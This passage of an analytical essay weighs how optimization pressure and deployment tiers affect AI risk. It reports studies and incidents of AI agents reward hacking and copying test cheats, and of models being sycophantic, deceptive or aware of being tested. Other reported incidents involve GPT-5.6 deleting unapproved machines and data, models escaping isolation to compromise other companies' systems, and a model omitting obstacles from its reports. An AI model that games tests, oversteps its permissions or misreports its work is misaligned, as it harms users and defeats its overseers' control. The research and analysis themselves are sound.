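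This account also fits the success of inoculation prompting. If a model is told that cheating is welcome, it can cheat without becoming a dishonest character. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too weak a sense of identity, or too weak an association between cheating and wrongdoing, for the effect to appear reliably. Their models could also have memorized the three available tricks without learning a general habit of cheating.

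In the Fudan University survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A model that takes shortcuts may learn to treat the grader as separate from the task and aim to satisfy the grader. It could apply that strategy wherever someone checks its work. The two explanations are compatible, but testing for them differs somewhat. A developer worried about personas would look for malice, while one worried about this strategy would look for a model that behaves well only when it expects a check. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have used different models and data to support each explanation, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

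### Cheating that spreads without training

Models can also pick up bad behavior from each other without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. In the main experiments, all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

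Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where programs that passed the visible tests were labeled "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Single agents also cheated more often, without seeing an example, when they were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted: 30 of 68 (44%) did so.

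Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among those without one.

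However, the habit did not spread far. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

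Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment on contagion. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that was meant to prove mathematical conjectures with the proof checker Lean. One agent discovered that it could make a conjecture obviously true by redefining its symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems with valid proofs of the wrong statements.

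It is harder to say how much agents influence each other in ordinary use. In another recent incident, agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behavior more than it caused it.

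### Bad grading or hard training?

These experiments suggest that leakage comes mainly from rewarding cheating or harmful answers, and much less from intensive training itself. The best evidence is the pair of o3-mini models, which practiced the same tasks for the same number of steps, yet only the one with the weak grader became more deceptive. The benign answers in EMERGE also support this. As a control, Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in their programming tests and found no comparable rise in misalignment.

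*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model to give misaligned answers in one domain of an artificial data set and measured how far the misalignment spread to others. It spread more from tasks the model had originally learned well than from tasks it found hard, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause. If that holds for real tasks, bad training could do more damage on an easy task than on a hard one.

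Some evidence goes against this conclusion and suggests that harmless training may still have harmful effects. Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on ordinary human-written answers, including good ones, could make GPT-4o both slightly incoherent and misaligned. The misalignment almost disappeared when they excluded the incoherent models. Jose and Stastny's model that had read the invented documents became a little worse even with sound tests, going from 0.298 to 0.334 when the blackmail test was excluded.

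The controls also involved fairly little training. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted 24 steps, and the EMERGE models saw each example once. Neither study shows what happens when a developer trains a leading model for months against a grader that seems sound. With more optimization, a model is also more likely to find a flaw in the grader if there is one. The o3-mini model came to cheat 80% of the time only as training continued. Optimization pressure can therefore cause leakage indirectly, by teaching a model to routinely exploit a small gap in the grading.

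The stakes of a task are therefore a poor guide to the danger of training on it, which is a problem for the proposal to optimize freely in low-stakes uses. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model on compiler tuning, which has the lowest stakes of the four deployments, and grades it only on how fast the programs run and whether they pass a few visible tests. The model could earn a high score by storing the expected answers, which is one of the tricks that Jose and Stastny's models learned. Now suppose the developer trains the same model to plan power dispatch in a simulator that accurately checks reserves and line limits. The stakes are higher, but the model can score well only by producing safe plans, so it has little opportunity to learn cheating. Training on compiler tuning may then do more harm to the model's other uses than training on power dispatch.

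The support agent is harder to judge. If its grader rewards satisfied customers and ignores the refund policy, training will sometimes reward the agent for breaking a rule it has read, unless the policy leaves refunds to its discretion. The experiments with inoculation prompting suggest that whether a refund breaks a rule could affect what else the model learns, although nobody has tested this on refunds. Training a model to write adverts that get clicks raises a related problem, because persuasion can gradually become deception without breaking any rule.

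A developer should therefore check graders in every tier, including the lowest. A stricter automatic grader was enough in the o3-mini comparison, so a person doesn't have to approve each answer.

### Separate models for separate tiers

A more thorough remedy is to use a different model for each tier, so that training for low-stakes uses can't alter the weights used for high-stakes ones. The models can start as copies of the same original, as long as the developer separates them before any risky training begins.

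Domingues and colleagues trained their models by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed model. A company could use adapters to keep training for different tasks separate, with one for adverts and another for customer support, and remove either without affecting the other. Adapters take little storage, but each combination of model and adapter can behave differently, so each needs its own safety tests.

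Keeping a model separate also blocks useful transfer between domains. Training on correct health advice reversed most of the damage that training on insecure code had done to GPT-4o, and training on benign answers made the EMERGE models less deceptive. General-purpose models are valuable largely because what they learn in one subject helps in others. A grid operator with a wholly separate model would avoid the risks of training on coding and mathematics, but would also miss later improvements from it.

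Suppose a general-purpose model helps run the grid from the earlier example, where a blackout costs €2 billion and has a yearly probability of 0.001. If careless training on another task raised that probability by a tenth, to 0.0011, the expected loss would grow by €200,000 a year. It would be worth paying up to that amount each year for a separate model that removed the whole increase. Repairing the flawed grader might remove the same increase and would also protect the model's other uses, so it would be the better choice at the same price. The size of the increase is invented, and no experiment has measured one for a system like this.

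A separate model for low-stakes uses can still harm the people who use it. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Before further training, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Further training on harmless human-written data raised the share of misaligned answers as much as threefold. If a company used such a model only for its lowest-stakes tier, it would keep the model away from the power grid, but a support agent built on it could still give dangerous advice to a customer who mentioned having a bad week.

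Separate weights also don't prevent the kind of spread that Vaid studied. If a lightly checked coding model and a heavily checked one work in the same code repository, the second can still read the first one's accepted cheats and copy them. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an older model. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. A company that separates its models by tier would need to apply the stricter tier's checks to anything that both models can read.

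## How small harms add up and cross into other domains

Giving each tier its own model stops training for one use from changing the model used for another. But a use that looks low-stakes on its own can still cause serious harm through its effects on the outside world. AI systems influence the people who read their output and the markets they set prices in. They also have access to other computer systems, and they sometimes make discoveries that other people can misuse.

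### Many small errors with one cause

Suppose an AI system makes N decisions, and the error in each gains or loses a company an amount that averages zero, with standard deviation σ. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions. If any two errors have correlation r, each of those covariances is rσ², so the standard deviation of the total is

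σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

If the errors in a million decisions are independent (r = 0) and each has a standard deviation (σ) of €1, gains and losses nearly cancel, and the total typically strays about €1,000 from zero. If the correlation between errors (r) is 0.01, which is too small to notice by comparing a few decisions, the total typically strays about €100,000.

Once N is well above 1/r, the spread is roughly Nσ√r, so it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With r = 0.01, a million decisions average out no better than 100 independent ones.

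Copying one model everywhere makes r positive. A thousand copies of one agent tend to misread a refund policy in the same way, whereas a thousand human support workers misread it in different ways, and some of their mistakes offset each other. A company could reduce the spread from €100,000 to about €32,000 by splitting its million decisions evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, but in practice different models share many flaws. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

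A company can survive correlated errors if it corrects them quickly. The support agent from the earlier example handles about 192,000 conversations a week and can lose at most €5 in each. If the same misreading costs the full €5 in one conversation out of ten, the company loses €96,000 before the next weekly retraining, which it can probably afford. But if 500 similar companies use the same model, together they lose €48 million that week, while each sees only its own €96,000 loss.

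Sorting by use can't catch this, even if all 500 companies label their agents correctly, because the label describes one company's use and not how many copies are in service. Insurers are better placed to notice, since they already limit how many policies they sell against a single flood or earthquake and could do the same for a single model. Developers can also release an update to a few customers first, so that a flaw affects fewer decisions before anyone finds it.

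The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. Christiano warns about harmful change in tiny steps, where the errors all push in one direction and so add up even faster. Training a system to influence people can produce such errors.

### Training a model to win people over

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes for political candidates and get engagement on posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each chose the one they preferred. The simpler training method taught the model to write more like the message most of them chose. A second method also taught it to predict the reasons they gave.

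GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for several problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
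| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the large relative changes are small in absolute terms. The 40% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches comes from about four extra pitches in 1,024. Qwen's new pitches were also barely more appealing than its old ones, with simulated buyers preferring them only 50.5% of the time. Llama's training worked better. Simulated buyers preferred its new pitches 55.9% of the time, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

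Disinformation on social media showed both the largest rise and the only fall. Qwen's rate nearly tripled while Llama's dropped by more than a quarter, and the two models ended up less than a percentage point apart. Training for engagement may therefore push a model toward whatever level of disinformation its audience rewards, which for Llama was lower than its starting level.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common, by an average of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior became slightly less common. So there is fairly good evidence that competition for an audience leads to exaggeration, but mixed evidence that it leads to outright falsehood.

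OpenAI's service treats training differently depending on its use. It rejected the election data El and Zou tried to use to train GPT-4o-mini, but they found no comparable limits on training for sales or engagement. Anyone setting safeguards by use would find this division natural, because elections matter more than gadget adverts. The restriction covers the two election problems in the table but leaves out social media, where Qwen's disinformation rose most.

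The law already forbids deceptive adverts, and El and Zou based their check for misleading pitches on the US law against deceptive trade practices. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and a buyer or regulator could act on a claim like that. But enforcement gets harder as the number of adverts grows. At Llama's rates, a million adverts would include about 3,200 more misleading ones after training, each causing too small a loss for the buyer to sue. Consumer law also doesn't cover populist rhetoric, which is legal.

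### A flattering chatbot and a companion app

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, ChatGPT validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This change and several others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

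Before the launch, the update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' ratings, despite its testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

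The company noticed the error within days and reversed it, which a supporter of light safeguards could fairly cite as the system working. But OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a fault seriously harms one user in a million, it harms 500 people in a week, and restoring an old model does not undo what someone did on the faulty one's advice. OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

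Sorting by use would not have helped much, because ChatGPT has many uses. OpenAI sorted by type of failure instead. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress, and it judged personality more informally, so sycophancy got lighter treatment. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

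Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters as entertainment, and its app reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. But some teenagers talked to them for hours a day and confided in them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. She alleged that Character.AI had designed the product to keep children engaged and had failed to protect them. Other families filed similar suits.

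In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

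"Entertainment" accurately described what the company sold, but not who used it or what for. Someone deciding whether the product needed heavy safeguards could have seen the danger in advance by also asking how old the users were and how long their conversations lasted. In October 2025 the company adopted a rule that sorts users by age, which it could have done at the start.

Lawsuits pressured Character.AI to change. Liability works best when a victim can identify the product and show that it caused the harm, and when the company can afford to pay. But these lawsuits began only after children had died. Liability deters the first death only if the company already expects to be sued when no one has yet brought a case, and Character.AI was selling a new kind of product.

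### Prices that rise without an agreement

When several petrol sellers optimize their prices at once, their customers can end up worse off even though every system does exactly what its owner wants. Petrol pricing otherwise looks like a good use for unconstrained optimization, because the goal is profit, which a company can measure directly, and a bad price costs little and lasts a few hours.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known simulation in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In each period, two simulated firms chose from 15 prices. Each firm's algorithm kept a table Q(s, p) of how much profit it expected in the long run from charging price p in situation s, where the situation was the pair of prices from the period before. After each period, it updated the entry it had just used:

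Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, p′))

Here π is the profit the algorithm just made, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices p′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much each new result counts, and δ = 0.95 sets how much the algorithm values future profit. The algorithms started by trying prices at random and gradually settled on the ones that had worked. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

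The researchers measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtained:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the firms do as well as a monopoly. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.9 with two firms and averaged 0.56 with four.

High prices normally tempt each firm to undercut the other, but these algorithms had, in effect, learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to lower its price for one period, the other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several periods.

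The paper's basic market shows why the threat works. If the product costs €1 to supply, competing firms would charge about €1.47 and colluding firms about €1.92. Each firm would make 22 cents per potential customer under competition and 34 cents under collusion. A firm that undercut a colluding rival by the most profitable amount would make 41 cents, 7 cents more than by colluding. But if both firms then charged the competitive price for just one period, it would make 11 cents less than by colluding. An algorithm that values future profit therefore does better by keeping its price high.

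These algorithms typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, and a real market would change long before they finished. This objection is weaker for language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a similar market. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

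German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, since they must report every price change to the government. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, in smaller steps, or faster in response to rivals. In the first version of the study, from 2020, stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one station adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit algorithms that slowly learned not to compete.

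The researchers inferred which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some. They also could not observe the algorithms punishing price cuts. But reduced competition is the most likely explanation, because if the software had merely helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

The harm to each driver is small. If a station's margin was 8 cents per liter, a 28% increase in that margin adds about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank. Nobody would sue over that amount, but it adds up to about €1.1 million for every million fill-ups.

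Sorting by use would almost certainly have put this software in the lowest tier. Testing the software wouldn't have changed that, because one station's system did no measurable harm until a rival station installed one too. Finding the harm would have required examining the whole local market, which is a job for competition authorities.

Competition law mainly targets agreements. In the United States and the European Union, firms may generally watch each other's prices and respond to them, as long as they don't coordinate. It may therefore be legal for firms to use algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high, as in the simulation.

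Prosecutors have had more success when rivals share software and data. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' private data. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using such data to set current rents and require any private data used to train RealPage's models to be at least a year old. By contrast, in a case about Las Vegas hotels, also in 2025, a federal appeals court held that rivals don't break the law merely by licensing the same pricing software, if they don't share confidential information through it.

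Some states have gone further. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents, and a California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that several companies share and that use competitors' data. These laws would apply to a shared service like RealPage's, but they would be harder to apply to two petrol stations that each train their own model on public prices.

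### What a hijacked tool could reach

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's first report on the theft. The attackers had spent about five months breaking into employees' computers, partly by offering one engineer a fake job. On October 20, they used the engineer's compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to withdraw the money.

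The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. By November 3, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

It is less certain how much the AI tool contributed. In late November, Binance's co-chief executive He Yi said the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she thought overly broad access might be linked to the theft, but investigators had not yet established the final technical cause. The other known steps, such as the fake interview, did not require AI.

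If an attacker takes control of an internal tool for engineers, the possible loss depends on what the tool can access. Anyone sorting tools by use would probably consider it low-stakes, since it serves no customers and moves no money itself. Suppose an attacker could use it to steal $6.3 billion, and the chance of that theft is one in 10,000 per year. The expected loss is then $630,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $200,000 and prevents half of such thefts is worth buying. Sorting by access could have caught this risk beforehand, and a tool's permissions are easier to check than a prediction of how people will use it.

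An even simpler answer from security practice is to limit access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer who wrote about the theft for a Korean news site, recommends granting permission to read separately from permission to change, and permission to draft separately from permission to send. He argues that a company's liability after such an attack will depend largely on whether excessive permissions and weak controls made the damage worse.

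The theft may show the danger of relaxing access controls while a company adopts AI. It is not evidence against hard optimization as such, because nothing in Binance's account suggests that the AI tool was pursuing a badly chosen target. A supporter of the proposal could say that limiting access is ordinary engineering practice, required even for unconstrained systems. That is a good answer as long as companies still follow ordinary practice when they are in a hurry.

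### Mathematics that breaks codes

Successes can be dangerous even in computer-checked mathematics, which seemed like the best case for hard optimization. Much of the internet's security depends on certain mathematical problems being difficult to solve.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in the field, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

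HAWK depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, and Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

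The attack put nobody at risk, because HAWK was not in use. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers.

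According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat from the discoveries. In a separate notice on the same day, the NSA alone called them a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments can be true if an attack is currently difficult but would be very damaging, though outsiders can't tell whether that is the case without the details.

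Sorting by use could have identified at least part of the danger here, because both companies were deliberately testing whether their models could break codes. It would be less reliable for ordinary mathematics, since a request to find the symmetries of a lattice needn't mention signatures, and a student might ask for the same calculation as someone trying to forge signatures. It may become clear why the answer matters only after the model has found it.

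Being easy to check doesn't make a result safe, either. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A thief could do the same. A less complete result from the same project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, took Claude about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to confirm. So the automatic checking that lets people optimize hard in mathematics also makes dangerous results usable sooner.

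Cryptographers have a strong argument against restricting this research. They trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so finding a flaw in HAWK before anyone adopted it was a success. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that AI became good at codebreaking at nearly the best possible time, because the world is already replacing older cryptography and is still choosing some of the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI add that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, so stopping their own work would not keep the weaknesses secret.

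This supports searching hard while controlling who sees the results. The two companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Organizations that take longer will remain exposed if someone else finds the same weaknesses.

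## Why the same task becomes riskier as systems grow more capable

The stakes of a task depend partly on what the system doing it can access, as the hijacked tool at Binance showed. According to an older argument, a sufficiently capable system could do enormous harm even on a trivial task and without any attacker.

### The paperclip argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, whose top goal is to make paperclips. The system turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The harm comes from pursuing a harmless goal without limit, and it requires no malice.

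*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and more ability, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. For example, a system that makes paperclips and one that calculates digits of pi could both use all the electricity they can get.

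The argument has three premises: the system has wide reach, its goal has no stopping point, and people can't correct it in time.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that giving a system a quota may not make it stop. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. After making a million, it may still put the chance of a miscount at one in 100,000. A recount that lowers this to one in a million raises its expected score by 0.000009. If there is no penalty for recounting, that is always better than stopping. If each recount subtracts 0.00001 points, the system stops at once. A goal therefore needs a penalty for effort, or a fixed budget, as well as a quota. The penalty also has to cover everything the system might use, including other people's computers.

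The table compares the four deployments, in their usual form, with the three premises.

| Deployment | Reach | Stopping point | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | A list of standard transformations | A set number of attempts | One command restores the old setting |
| Adverts | Text that an advertiser may choose | None for total clicks | The advertiser withdraws the text |
| Support agent | Orders, refunds and customer records | Each conversation ends | Staff can fix records but may not recover money |
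| Grid dispatch | Every power plant in a region | Supply matches demand | Often too late to prevent a blackout |

None of the four uses meets all three conditions. Grid dispatch has the highest stakes, even though its goal is limited, because a fairly simple program can black out a region. The paperclip argument therefore adds little to the case for safeguarding the grid. It matters more for the other three uses, because what those systems can affect and when they stop could change even if the uses are still called by the same names.

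Suppose a company replaces its compiler tuner with an AI agent that can run any command on the company's servers, and tells the agent to keep making the software faster. The company would still call this compiler tuning, but unlike the tuner, the agent can edit the programs and the tests, rent more computers, and continue until someone stops it.

### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that advanced AI need not resemble Bostrom's agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers usually picture superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he suggested looking instead at what AI systems do, which is to perform tasks that somebody wants done, with limited time and resources.

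The forum LessWrong defines an AI service in Drexler's sense by these limits and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. A translation service, for example, takes a document and returns it in another language. It could translate better than any person without needing unrelated resources such as a steel mill. Drexler thinks many such services together could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, including developing new services.

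Drexler also argues that hard optimization can make a service more predictable, because effort spent on anything outside the task lowers its score. This is good support for the proposal if the limits on the task are real. For example, a compiler tuner that can only choose from a list will always return an item from that list, however hard it searches.

Limits on each service don't necessarily limit the system as a whole. A series of short tasks can continue indefinitely if a program starts a new run whenever the last one ends. A planning service that can give work to other services can affect whatever they can affect.

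Developers also face commercial pressure to loosen the limits. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise, since waiting for a person is slow. Products have moved in that direction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model that operates a computer for its user, suggests using it to update customer records, install software and hunt for apartments. These tasks do end, but apartment hunting could involve contacting landlords, sharing financial details and paying a deposit, and the user may not have said which of these steps the agent is allowed to take.

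The same announcement shows how a fixed time limit can become weaker as models get faster. On a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with about 75 for Sol. A one-hour limit would stop the older model before it finished a typical task, but the newer one could finish and get halfway through another.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

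An agent with a strictly limited task can still do harm if its permissions extend beyond that task. In an internal OpenAI case reported by eWeek, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). GPT-5.6 couldn't find them, so it chose three others without approval, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

In tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user had not requested, although the rates were low. Rare failures still reached customers, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists whole operational databases among the losses developers reported.

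A more serious case occurred during OpenAI's internal security testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The task was unusual, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. But the case shows that a capable model can obtain more access than people intend to give it.

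OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test was meant to provoke overreach, so the 48% doesn't describe everyday use. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the behavior is gone. If a model passed 300 such trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

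The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), CNA's republication of the Reuters story, says the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

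GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence about how it behaves in use.

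Overreach got worse, then better, then worse again within a few months. A company that classified its support agent while the agent ran on GPT-6 Astra could not assume the classification would still fit the next version, even if nothing else about the agent changed.

A better-behaved model can also increase the potential damage, because companies trust it with more. Suppose an older agent oversteps once in 100 tasks and can destroy at most €100 of value each time, so its expected loss is at most €1 per task. A newer agent oversteps only once in 10,000 tasks, so the company gives it access to systems worth €1 million. Its expected loss could be as high as €100 per task, even though it oversteps 100 times less often. Boeing similarly gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more authority during development without adequately reassessing the risks. Giving a reliable system more access is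 often sensible, but each increase needs its own justification.

### When writing code stops being routine

Writing code is one of the most common uses of AI, and most of that code is easy to test and undo. But engineers at AI companies also write the code that trains the next model. If AI does enough of that work, this everyday task begins to affect how quickly AI improves.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for this effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain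 the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without this help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access would have reason for doubt.

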